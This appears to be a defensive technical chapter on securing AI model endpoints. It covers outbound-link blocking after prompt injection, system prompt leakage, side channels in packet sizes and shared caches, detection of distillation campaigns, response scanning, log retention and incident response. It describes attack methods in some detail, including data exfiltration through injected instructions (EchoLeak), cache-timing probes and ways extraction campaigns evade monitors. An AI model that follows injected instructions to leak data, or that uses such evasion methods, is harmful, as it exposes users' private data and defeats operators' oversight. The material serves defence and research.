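Blocking outbound links and images is a sensible second line of defence because it works even after the model has followed a malicious instruction. An operator can block outside images in answers and show links as plain text. This is somewhat less convenient for users, who can no longer click through to a source.

EchoLeak and ReLeak show how hard it is to find every way data can leave a system. The operator has to know what each approved service does with a request, and what happens to the documents an assistant creates and the code it runs. The Gemini case shows that the operator also has to account for any tool that writes where an outsider can read. For an agent with many tools, it is safer to start with no outside access and approve each destination separately than to start with full access and block the dangerous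 ones.

Requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends data out can help where blocking would be too restrictive. The user needs to see what the assistant is about to send and to whom. Gemini's users would have learned very little from a request to approve "a new calendar event", but the full text of the event and its list of viewers would probably have alarmed them. People who approve dozens of harmless actions a day will stop reading the requests, so the operator should keep them for the few actions that send private data outside the company.

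### Does it matter if a system prompt leaks?

Many developers think a leaked system prompt is harmless if it contains no secrets. There is a good case for this, because an operator who assumes that users will read the prompt has to put passwords and permission rules somewhere safer. OWASP likewise advised developers in its 2025 guidance not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Google and OpenAI have put the system prompts of their Gemini and Codex coding tools in public source code, apparently without ruining either product.

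It is hard to decide what counts as a secret. The prompts that *Just Ask* extracted contained rules for resisting manipulation and descriptions of what the content filters covered. An attacker who has these can see what the defences look for and plan around them. This helps the attacker, but only modestly if the important restrictions are in software and the attacker could have found the rest by trial and error. A small company whose product is largely a carefully written prompt may lose business, because a competitor can quickly copy it.

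A prompt can also contain sensitive information that nobody thought of as confidential. Suppose the insurer's prompt includes an instruction to refer any claim above $5,000 to a human investigator. The instruction contains no passwords or customer names, but a dishonest customer who reads it could claim $4,900 to avoid the investigator. The insurer can move the threshold into server code, where the model can't see it, and leave in the prompt only what it would be willing to publish.

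## What the size and timing of responses reveal

A response can disclose protected information even when its text reaches only the intended recipient. The information leaks through a side channel, which is any system behavior that reveals it indirectly, such as message size or response time. The table lists the main side channels at model endpoints.

| What the attacker measures | Where the attacker must be | What it reveals | Main condition |
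|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes and timing of encrypted packets | On the network between the user and the endpoint | The topic, sometimes the gist | Sample traffic from the same model or application |
| How soon an answer starts | In another account that shares the victim's cache | Whether someone recently sent a particular text | The attacker already has the text |
| The count of cached tokens in the attacker's own responses | In another account at the same relay | The same, plus exact words in one controlled test | The relay pools its customers |
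| When the attacker's other requests finish | In another account on the same server | Whether someone recently sent a particular text | A well-timed burst of requests, so far only in laboratories |

### Reading encrypted packets

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending tokens as the model produces them. Encryption hides the text but adds only a fixed amount to its length, so the size of each packet reveals the length of the text inside.

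Suppose the fixed amount is 200 bytes and the insurer's assistant streams "Your claim is denied" one word at a time, with a space before each word after the first. An observer sees packets of 204, 206, 203 and 207 bytes. If the last word were "approved", the last packet would be 209 bytes.

Many sentences fit the same lengths, but few are plausible answers. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used this fact to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The observer could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

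In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether an observer could recognise one topic without reconstructing any text. The two Microsoft researchers sent 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal to 28 commercial models, repeating each phrasing 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on packet sizes and the time between packets, and tested them on phrasings left out of training.

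A classifier's precision is the share of the conversations it flags that are about the topic. Its recall is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. McDonald and Bar Or scored each attack by its precision averaged over all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 50%. The best attack scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

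### When the topic is rare

Nearly half the conversations in that experiment were about money laundering, but on a real network hardly any would be. If there are 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic, then

precision = r ÷ (r + 10,000 × f)

where r is the recall and f is the share of other conversations flagged by mistake. A classifier that catches half the target conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest has a precision of only 0.5%.

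McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio and got 100% precision on 17 models, at a recall of up to 20%. That figure is less certain than it looks, because it seems to mean only that there were no false alarms among about 2,340 unrelated test questions. This test size is inferred from four of the models, whose precision falls to 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what a single false alarm in about 2,340 questions would produce. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000 would, more often than not, also raise no false alarms in a test of that size, but its real precision at 20% recall would be about 9%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise interpreting these projections conservatively.

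The target was also narrow. All 100 phrasings ask much the same thing, so the models' answers probably resemble each other more than answers about a topic such as political dissent would. But the attack improved with more training data, and an observer who watches the same person for weeks can draw on more than one conversation. A government might find even 9% precision useful for deciding whom to watch more closely.

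### From the topic to the conversation

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole conversations. Their attacker first uses the same application as the victim and records many conversations along with their traffic. The attacker then finds the recorded conversations whose traffic most resembles the victim's, and a language model uses them to write a likely answer that fits the observed packets. A second model infers the question from that answer.

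On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average, despite the defences then in use. A reconstruction counted as a success if its meaning was at least 50% similar to the original, even if the wording differed. Reconstruction is easier for specialised applications because their users ask about a limited range of subjects. An observer of a general chatbot would need many more samples.

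Speculative decoding, which some providers use to speed up their models, creates another pattern. A fast process drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them together and keeps those that pass. Predictable text therefore arrives in larger bursts. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that a query can be identified from these bursts with over 90% accuracy.

Speculative decoding can also leak exact text if the drafts come from a store of confidential documents. An abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reports a leak rate of more than 25 tokens a second. *Speedbumps* (2026) links this leak to systems that retrieve their drafts, so it does not threaten every service that uses speculative decoding.

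### Finding another customer's text in a cache

Caching reduces the processing needed when a prompt repeats an earlier prompt's opening, so the answer starts sooner. When customers share a cache, one can send a prompt, time how long the answer takes to start, and learn whether someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024, using their own accounts as both victim and attacker. To attempt a cache hit, the victim's account sent 5,000 random letters, and the attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. To produce a miss, they sent fresh random letters. They collected 250 timings of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions:

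D = the maximum over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F(t) is the share of answers that started within t seconds. If 80% of the attempted hits and 30% of the misses started within half a second, D is at least 0.5. Without caching, a gap that large would almost never occur in 250 pairs. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if the probability of the observed gap arising by chance was below one in 100 million.

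Seven providers each shared a cache among all their customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within each organisation, as its documentation said. After Gu and colleagues warned the providers, at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation.

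An attacker can use a shared cache to check whether someone else has sent a particular text, but needs a copy of the text first. For example, someone with a supposed leak of a competitor's system prompt could find out whether anyone is using it. Gu and colleagues could not extract unknown prompts word by word, because one extra cached token changed the response time too little to detect reliably. Each guess was also cached, so a wrong guess could look like a hit when repeated.

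### Relays that merge their customers

Keeping a separate cache for each customer at the provider does not help if requests pass through a relay. OpenRouter, a popular relay, gives customers access to many providers through one account and by default forwards their requests with its own credentials. The provider then treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one customer, so they share a cache.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that reached them directly. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported cached text from another account every time, and OpenAI did in 4.8% of requests. Fireworks reported no cache counts, but its response times showed sharing. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys. Fahey told OpenRouter about the sharing in November 2025. OpenRouter asked to see his code but did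 not respond after he gave it access.

The problem persisted into the following summer. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined 28 widely used closed models on OpenRouter and found that accounts could read each other's cache state on 12 of them. One model showed no sharing on the route tested, and the other 15 were untested or gave inconclusive results. These attacks don't need precise timing, because many providers report in each response how many input tokens came from the cache.

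Sun and colleagues used these counts on one commercial route to recover eight consecutive words of a secret they had planted. This is the clearest case of a cache leaking exact words from a service in use, but each word came from a known list of four, so there were only 65,536 possible secrets. A real prompt can have tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position.

### Padding, batching and fake packets

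A provider can hide packet sizes by adding random text to each message, sending several tokens together or mixing in fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three defenses on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat more data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
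| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked much better on most of the other models tested, but it does not guarantee safety. Claude 3 Haiku already sent about six tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 91.2% on it. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time. The attack scored 83.5% on that model, but the attack's projected precision for a rare topic was below 1%.

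OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, while some other providers declined or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks. Their view is reasonable for a general chatbot, where a few false alarms ruin an attack's precision, but less so for a medical application whose traffic an attacker can sample in advance. Zhang and colleagues examined seven kinds of deployment and found full defences in only one.

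Sending the whole answer at once would hide the sequence of token lengths, but users would have to wait for it, and its total length would still be visible unless the provider padded it. An operator could reasonably accept the wait for short answers about someone's health and keep streaming everything else.

### Delaying answers from the cache

A provider could keep a shared cache but delay fast responses so that they look like slow ones. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) does this only when someone seems to be testing many guesses against the same sensitive text. In tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, it cut one attack's success rate from 92.4% to 0.2%. Ordinary public requests slowed by at most 1.5%. On a smaller model, the response to a sensitive request under attack took 418 milliseconds to start instead of about 150.

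However, delaying the answer does not hide the computing time that the cache saved. Sun and Xiao (2026) point out in *Where the Savings Go* that when a server skips some work, every request waiting behind it finishes sooner. Their attacker sends a guess between two groups of short requests, then uses the finish times of the later group to work out whether the server skipped processing the guess's text.

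Sun and Xiao measured the attacker's advantage, which is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of doing so when it is not. With other traffic at up to half of one server's capacity, a single guess had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. On an otherwise idle server, the advantage was still at least 0.96 when they assumed that the response to the guess itself was perfectly disguised.

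They did not test Mirage, but it has the weakness they describe. It delays only the answer, while the server moves on to other requests, and it does not delay the first guess. Mirage may still stop attackers who need hundreds of guesses to reconstruct a secret, but probably not one who only wants to check a single text.

Adding random delays to every answer also slows the service. Cutting the attacker's advantage to 0.1 required delays averaging between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the length of the cached text and how the attacker arranged the requests. Sun and Xiao also prove that if customers cannot detect any effect of other people's cached text, they cannot get faster answers from it, though the provider can still save computing.

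The attack has practical difficulties. Checking a 1,024-token text on a half-busy server takes 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. When four servers shared the traffic without regard to what each had cached, a single guess had an advantage of at most 0.11, because it usually reached the wrong server. The text must also still be in the cache, where providers keep it for five minutes to 24 hours. Sun and Xiao tested the attack only on their own machines, so it is unknown how well it works on a commercial service.

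### Separate caches

Giving each customer a separate cache closes the timing channel between customers, because one customer's guess can never match another's cached text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) does this by tying each cache entry to the authenticated customer who created it.

Yan and Zhang found that separate caches made answers from the 14-billion-parameter model start 44% to 46% later. On a smaller model, a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches. Sun and colleagues estimated that separation would raise costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%. In their design, customers still share the public opening of a prompt, such as a coding tool's standard instructions, and separation begins where the private text does. The two estimates measure different things, but the second design is the better choice for any service whose prompts begin with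 long public instructions, provided someone correctly marks where the public part ends.

The cache also has to be divided between the people who need protecting. The insurer's customers all reach the model through one account, so a separate cache for each account does not separate them from each other. The insurer would have to send the customer's identifier with each request, and the provider would have to use it to divide the cache. Some serving software already accepts such an identifier.

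### No trace in the victim's logs

Someone who only watches encrypted traffic sends nothing to the endpoint, so neither the insurer nor the provider has any record of the eavesdropping. A cache attack does leave a record of requests, but under the attacker's account. The victim's logs show an ordinary question and a correct answer, sent to the right person.

The provider could look for accounts that send bursts of long prompts asking for one-token answers, but honest customers who sort documents in bulk do the same. At a relay that pools its customers, even the provider cannot tell the attacker from the victim, because both use the relay's credentials. The victim is therefore unlikely to discover the leak, and the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence of how often it happens.

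## Detecting abuse and disclosure

Most incidents at a model endpoint leave evidence in telemetry, the records of requests and responses that providers and operators keep for monitoring. Whether anyone notices an incident depends on what they recorded and what they compare it with. Eavesdropping on encrypted traffic is an exception because it leaves no evidence for the victim to find.

### What to record

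The fields below come mostly from the Coalition for Secure AI's framework. Each can help to reveal different incidents.

| Field | Incidents it can help reveal |
|---|---|
| Identity | Use of a stolen key from an unfamiliar network; who received a disclosure |
| Prompt | Attempts to extract the system prompt; one template repeated across many accounts |
| Response | Personal data, credentials or memorised passages in an answer |
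| Model version | A thief's use of a model the company never runs; the release that began to disclose data |
| Token counts | Very long answers or reasoning; padded tool results |
| Latency | Congestion from requests built to be expensive |
| Retrieved documents | A file the user may not read; an attacker's email in the context |
| Tool calls | Agent loops; private data leaving through a tool |
| Session identifier | A slow extraction spread over many questions; runaway growth in one agent task |

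Every record needs a timestamp. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, also recommends logging each decision to allow or block a document and every change to permissions, connectors and keys.

Few of these fields are informative on their own. A 30,000-token answer may be the reply to a hard question, but 50 of them in one session with an insurance assistant are suspicious. The identity field has to record the customer as well as the API key, because all the insurer's customers share one key.

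### Baselines for spending and request rate

A baseline is a measure of normal use, such as an account's average daily spending over the past month. Monitoring software compares today's use with the baseline and sends an alert if the difference is too large.

Suppose the insurer's customers ask 10,000 questions a day at 1.6 cents each. The insurer spends $160 on an average day, with a standard deviation of $20, and sets an alert at $220, three standard deviations above the average. If daily spending follows a normal distribution, legitimate use will trigger the alert about once every two years. The alert would quickly catch a theft like the one in Mexico. A thief who spent only $20 a day would trigger it about one day in 44, and the spending on those days would look like that of a busy day.

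Baselines work badly for accounts whose normal use is large and irregular, which is one reason METR missed the theft it suffered. Narrower baselines help. If the insurer's key has never called the provider's most expensive model, even one call to that model is unusual, however little the call costs.

An attacker can also raise the baseline by increasing spending slowly. Suppose the software compares each day with the average of the previous 28 and sends an alert at 50% above it. Spending that grows 2% a day never exceeds that average by more than about 32%, but after 90 days it has reached almost six times its original level. Comparing each day with a fixed period that somebody has checked would catch this. It would also flag legitimate growth, so somebody has to review the fixed baseline from time to time.

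Request rates have a similar weakness. OWASP calculates that an attack needing 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query a minute. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could finish in ten minutes without exceeding that rate on any of them. A limit on everyone's combined use would slow the attack, but it would also delay honest customers.

### Linking accounts

Providers therefore look for groups of accounts under common control. They compare payment details, internet addresses, request metadata and prompts, then list the accounts that probably belong together.

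Attackers can buy services that hide the simplest links between their accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report describes nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that route traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared card or address may identify a reseller with several clients. A shared internet address can also link unrelated people, since everyone in a university may use the same one.

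Prompts are harder to disguise when a campaign needs many of one kind. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare 1,500 new prompts with a sample of past honest ones:

score = average similarity within the new prompts + average similarity within the old prompts − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

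If both groups cover the same mix of subjects, the score is close to zero. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds nearly all the scores from comparing honest samples with each other. It caught every window containing only attack prompts and raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest windows. When attack prompts made up 10% of the traffic, it caught 93.7% of windows, but at 5% it caught only 59%.

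The same type of detector did much worse on real chat logs in Khilar (2026), *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. Its false-alarm rate was 11.6%, although Khilar had set the threshold for a rate of 1%. The most likely reason is that Liu and colleagues drew their honest test prompts from the same collections as the reference prompts, while real users' interests change from week to week.

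Khilar's best detector looks for accounts whose prompts differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction. An attacker who mixes in ordinary prompts makes each account's difference smaller but leaves its direction the same. The table gives results for 17 weeks of logs that Khilar had not used to design the detector. Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts.

| Traffic added to the week | Share of weeks with an alarm |
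|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| Questions from a public maths dataset | 100% |
| Half maths questions, half ordinary prompts | 57% |
| Real users' prompts, with more of the useful ones | 4% |
| An honest customer testing the model from 10 accounts | 100% |

The detector cannot distinguish a distiller from a customer running a standard maths test, because both send the same questions. Detection also fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set the threshold.

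These tests were also easier than a provider's real task, since the attacker's accounts made up at least 14% of those monitored. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable when that share was 2.5% or less. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. Relays like Moonshot's are even harder to detect because they forward real customers' questions. Moonshot's accounts averaged about six requests a day, too few for any one account to look unusual.

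Evading detection reduced the attacker's gains. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small student model at most 42% as much as the easily detected maths questions did. This result comes from one student model and one maths test, and a relay with real customers would not have the same shortage of useful prompts.

Timing can help a provider find the rest of a campaign once it has identified some of the accounts. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and when one finishes, another soon starts. Forty independent customers would not take turns like this. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), the provider already knew a fifth of each campaign's accounts and used 20 minutes of timing data to rank the others among 742. When a campaign chose accounts at random, its members ranked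 above unrelated accounts at least 92% of the time, but this fell to only 72% when a campaign rotated through its accounts in order.

An honest company that spread its work over ten keys was the easiest group to find. Timing can show that accounts share software, but the provider needs other evidence to tell what the software is for. An attacker can also run a separate program for each account, which produces the same timing as unrelated honest customers.

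Anthropic says the defences it runs on live traffic have a false-positive rate below 0.1% and have led to tens of thousands of banned accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It also says that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, but it can only count extraction it recognises. The low false-positive rate does not show how many distillers the system misses.

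### Scanning responses

An operator can scan each response for personal data and credentials before the user sees it. This can catch disclosures that linking accounts does not, such as when a single question asked in good faith produces someone else's phone number. Many API keys have a fixed prefix followed by random characters, so software can search for that pattern and block or mask any match.

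*SecretSifter* performed best of the nine credential scanners compared in *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026). It found 151 of the 194 credentials in a set of web applications (77.8%) and raised 24 false alarms, so 86.3% of its alerts were correct. Another scanner raised 1,402 false alarms on the same material. These results probably overstate SecretSifter's accuracy. According to *SecretSifter* (2026), the scanner's developer also ran the evaluation, used a single organisation's applications and already knew which kinds of credential they contained. Chatbot answers may also contain different kinds of errors from web traffic.

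Personal data is harder to find because much of it has no fixed form. "Her oncologist moved the appointment" reveals that a woman probably has cancer, without giving a name or number. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio, a widely used open-source scanner, found only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio also found 7% of disguised items, such as a number with its digits spelled out.

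Language models are therefore the better scanners, though they raise more false alarms on personal data than on credentials. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) tested language models on files that researchers had uploaded with their papers. GPT-5 found all 50 cases of exposed credentials, with 3 false alarms, and 42 of 44 cases of exposed personal data, with 16 false alarms. At the example prices given earlier, having a model read a 400-token answer and 500 tokens of instructions would add about 0.2 cents to the insurer's 1.6-cent request.

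If the application streams a response, displaying each word as it arrives, the customer may read most of a phone number before the scanner has received all of it. The application can hold back the last few dozen tokens until the scanner has checked them, which adds a short delay. The scanner also has to check links and tool calls, since the EchoLeak attack hid stolen data in an image address.

Operators can add marker strings to their data, which are invented text that no legitimate response should contain. The insurer might put a fictitious claim file in its index with a random 16-character reference. With 36 possible letters and digits for each character, there are about 8 × 10²⁴ such references, so the model would practically never produce the right one by chance. An alert for this reference therefore almost certainly means that text from the file reached a response. If the insurer uses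 different markers in its index and its fine-tuning data, the marker also shows which of the two the text came from.

A marker's absence from model responses is much weaker evidence than its presence. Each marker covers only the file that contains it, and a model can summarise that file without repeating the marker. OWASP recommends similar traps for agents, using resources that no agent has a legitimate reason to open.

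### Checking retrieved documents against permissions

The text of a claim file doesn't show whether the customer reading it is its owner. The insurer can find out by comparing the documents in the model's context for each request with those the customer was allowed to read at the time. Permission checks before retrieval should prevent mismatches, and this comparison finds the cases where they failed. It lists the mismatched documents and the people whose requests retrieved them, and it doesn't require a statistical threshold.

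The comparison needs a source of permissions separate from the search index. If it uses the index's nightly copy, it will repeat the index's mistakes and approve documents that an employee lost access to that morning. The log also has to identify the person behind the request, because an agent often retrieves files through a service account that is allowed to read everything.

A mismatch between a user's permissions and those on a retrieved document shows that the document reached the model, but only the response shows whether the user learned anything from it. Comparing permissions also misses files shared too widely by mistake and thefts like EchoLeak, because the permissions match in both cases. An answer reused from a cache may involve no retrieval, leaving nothing to compare.

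### Why most alerts can be false

When abuse is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. An eavesdropper looking for one rare topic has the same problem. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are abusive, and its detector catches 90% of abusive requests with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The detector would flag 90 abusive requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests would be abusive.

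True alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

False alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Share of alerts that are true = 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

One person spending five minutes on each alert would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to review them all. Automatically blocking every flagged request would interrupt about 111 legitimate requests for each abusive one it stopped.

The provider can detect abuse much more accurately by judging whole accounts. Suppose the requests come from about 100,000 accounts with 100 requests each, ten of those accounts sent ten abusive requests each, and the provider reviews an account only after five alerts. An abusive account averages about nine alerts. If false alarms are random, an honest account averages 0.1 alerts, and its chance of reaching five is about 7 in 100 million. The provider would almost certainly find all ten abusive accounts without flagging an honest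 one.

That result depends on two assumptions, and the table shows what happens when either fails.

| Situation | Abusive accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten abusive accounts, false alarms at random | 10 of 10 | Almost certainly none |
| Ten abusive accounts, all false alarms from 1,000 honest accounts | 10 of 10 | Nearly all 1,000 |
| The same 100 abusive requests spread over 100 accounts | None | Almost certainly none |

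The middle row is realistic because honest customers tend to repeat the same kinds of requests. A company that runs maths tests on models will set off the detector each time it runs them. The last row shows why providers need to link accounts before they count alerts.

A second check also helps. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that uses little compute to screen every exchange for harmful content and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. If a second check kept 95% of the true alerts in the example and removed 99% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alerts would remain. If both classifiers made the same mistakes, the second would remove far fewer false alerts.

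Anthropic's error rate of under 0.1% could mean up to 10,000 errors in 10 million requests or up to 100 in 100,000 accounts, depending on which unit it applies to. These errors can have serious consequences for customers, since The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries among the penalties for persistent abusers.

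### Who can run each check

Neither the provider nor its customer can use all these methods well alone.

| Method | Model provider | Application operator |
|---|---|---|
| Usage baselines | Can count tokens on every key immediately, but does not know which large jobs the customer planned | Knows its own plans, but cannot compare itself with other accounts |
| Account linking | Can compare all its customers | Can link only its own users |
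| Response scanning | Can search the training data for a match | Knows its own customers' details and where it put markers |
| Permission comparison | Normally cannot do it | Can do it if it logged the retrieval |

The insurer and the provider can share some of what they know. The insurer could attach a coded customer identifier to each request, so that the provider could warn it about a customer's extraction attempts without learning who the customer is. A distiller can also divide a campaign among several companies' models, leaving each provider able to see only part of it. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories and cloud providers.

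### Investigation against privacy

Most of these methods require storing what users wrote. A complete log of the insurer's assistant would contain descriptions of injuries and burglaries, along with bank details, in one searchable place. Anyone who stole it would get far more than a single bad answer could disclose.

Providers' logs can contain the secrets of people who never chose to send the provider anything. Among the requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude, Anthropic found internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies. An engineer had entered them into what looked like Kimi. Anthropic discovered the relay because it could read the exchanges, which also gave it access to the credentials.

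Microsoft warns that minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs make it harder to establish what a user saw or what data a model accessed. If the insurer logs only times and token counts, and a customer reports seeing a stranger's claim, the insurer cannot confirm or refute the report, or tell whether the same thing happened to anyone else.

| Approach | What it protects | What an investigator loses |
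|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Details the scanner recognises | The details that would prove a disclosure |
| Short retention | Everything older than the limit | The early part of a slow attack |
| Restricted access | The whole log, from most staff | Little, apart from time |

Log redaction depends on the same scanners as response checking. If Presidio misses a diagnosis in an answer, it will miss it in the log too, and the diagnosis will remain in the redacted log. When redaction works, the log may show only that the answer contained a phone number. Replacing each number with a consistent code, and storing the key elsewhere, would let an authorised investigator check whose number it was.

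The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing a hash of the prompt, a short code computed from its text, when the full text is too sensitive. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a particular text passed through the system, but not to search for similar prompts, because changing one character produces a completely different code. Hashes of short items are also easy to reverse by guessing. For example, a thief could hash all million possible six-digit claim numbers in moments.

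Keeping logs for only a short time limits what a thief can take, but incidents often last longer than the retention period. The theft at METR went on for three weeks. With seven-day retention, most of the evidence would have been deleted before anyone looked.

Keeping the text and restricting access to it preserves the evidence best. The operator can encrypt the text, require two people to approve each search and record who read what. But the sensitive data is still stored, and an intruder with an administrator's credentials may be able to read all of it.

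A sensible compromise is to keep different fields for different lengths of time. To compare retrievals with permissions, the insurer needs only the customer's identifier, the document's identifier and version, and the permissions at the time. It could keep these for a year without storing any conversation. Numbers are better document identifiers than titles like "redundancy plan", which can themselves be revealing. The insurer still needs full prompts and responses to investigate injected instructions or memorised data. It could keep those under restricted access for perhaps 60 days, or longer for any session that has raised an alert.

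## Responding to an incident

After an alert or a complaint reveals an incident, responders contain it by stopping further harm, then remove its cause and restore the service. These steps come from ordinary incident response, but some work differently at a model endpoint. Two invented cases at the insurer illustrate this. In one, a thief is running up charges, and in the other, the assistant has shown a customer somebody else's record.

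### A key that is running up charges

Suppose the insurer rents its model through a cloud platform, and a developer has accidentally published a long-term access key to the cloud account. The insurer normally spends $160 a day on the account. At midnight on a Saturday, a thief starts running up charges of $30 a minute.

An alert goes out at 1:00, and the engineer on call reads it at 1:20. By then the thief has spent $2,400. She first has to rule out the insurer's own software, since a faulty nightly job can produce the same bill. In the log she finds calls from an unfamiliar network to an expensive model that the insurer never uses, so she declares an incident at 1:25.

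She then deactivates the key at the provider. Deleting it from the public code would not stop anyone who has already copied it. If the assistant uses the same key, it will stop working. She could issue a replacement first, but that might take 20 minutes and cost another $600. Few customers need the assistant at 1:30 a.m., so she accepts the outage.

The requests continue because, as in the CrowdStrike case, the thief has used the key to obtain temporary credentials, which can keep working until they expire. The engineer notices because she is watching the number of requests, which the bill might not have reflected for hours. At 1:45 she blocks every AI model for the whole account, and the requests stop. The theft has cost $3,150. If she had gone back to bed after deactivating the key and woken at nine, it would have cost $16,200.

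At 1:50 she asks the provider to keep its records of the traffic, check for credentials that still work and open a billing dispute. The provider may refuse a refund, but an early report at least shows when the insurer discovered the theft.

Next she copies the logs to a place that the thief's credentials cannot reach. She also checks that logging is still on, because an intruder with enough permissions can turn it off. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* warns that Amazon's Bedrock service does not log prompts and responses by default. Without that log, the insurer could see that somebody had called a model, but not what they sent or received.

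By 3:00 she is looking for other ways the thief could get in. She lists everything the stolen key did since its first use, which may have been days before the first large charge. The list includes a new account with a harmless name, so she searches for everything that account did and finds two more keys. She repeats the search for each new identity until she finds no more. If she missed one, the thief could resume using the models as soon as she unblocked them.

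On Saturday morning, her colleagues check whether the thief took any data. The stolen key gave access to the insurer's claim files, so they need records of which files it was used to open. Cloud services may log account changes but not file reads, unless the customer has turned on that extra logging.

They also look for anything the thief changed or added. In a hypothetical attack described by AWS, an intruder requests access to more models, removes an application's safeguards and adds false information to the documents the application searches. If the insurer only issued a new key and restarted its assistant after such an attack, customers would get false answers. An intruder can also act through the application itself, for example by making it send email. AWS warns that the log then shows the application's address as the source, so a search for unfamiliar addresses would miss this activity.

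The insurer restores the assistant with a new key that can call only the one model it needs, under a hard spending cap. The engineer keeps the other models blocked.

### A stranger's record in an answer

At 10:00 on a Monday, a customer sends the insurer a screenshot. She had asked about her own claim, and the assistant described another person's back injury. The support desk passes the message to the security team at 10:15. Because the model could have invented the details, the team finds the other person's file, checks the details against it, and confirms that they match.

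At 10:40 the team stops the assistant from retrieving claim files. It can still answer general questions using the insurer's policy documents. The team does not yet know the cause, but waiting to find it could allow more disclosures. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends that a company be able to take at least one containment step within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even without knowing the cause.

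The Coalition for Secure AI suggests making an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, while an engineer does it and the legal team gives advice. At 10,000 questions a day, the assistant would answer more than 800 during a two-hour wait for that advice. The insurer should therefore agree in advance that the commander can order the assistant taken offline without waiting for the legal team.

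The team now saves the customer's question, the full context, the exact response, and the model version and settings. It also saves the identifiers of the retrieved documents and their permissions at the time. It suspends automatic log deletion so that nothing relevant is lost during the investigation.

By the afternoon, the team has traced the fault to an update nine days earlier, which broke the permission check for some claim files. The assistant has answered about 90,000 questions since then. The team compares the retrieved documents with permissions and finds 212 requests in which the context contained another customer's file. The saved responses show that the model disclosed something from those files in 31 of those requests.

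| What the insurer saved | Requests it must treat as possible disclosures |
|---|---|
| Retrieved documents, permissions and responses | 31, all confirmed |
| Retrieved documents and permissions only | 212 |
| Neither | About 90,000 |

The records may also have spread inside the application. If the assistant stores answers for reuse, it could show one of the 31 to another customer even after the team has fixed the search. The conversations are also a risk because each follow-up question sends the earlier text back to the model. The team saves copies of these answers and conversations, then removes the originals from the live system. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on past conversations, it also has to exclude the affected ones from the training data.

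None of this retrieves the information from the customers who read it. The insurer can delete an answer from their chat history, but not from a screenshot. It can ask them to delete any copies and to confirm that they have, but it has no way to check.

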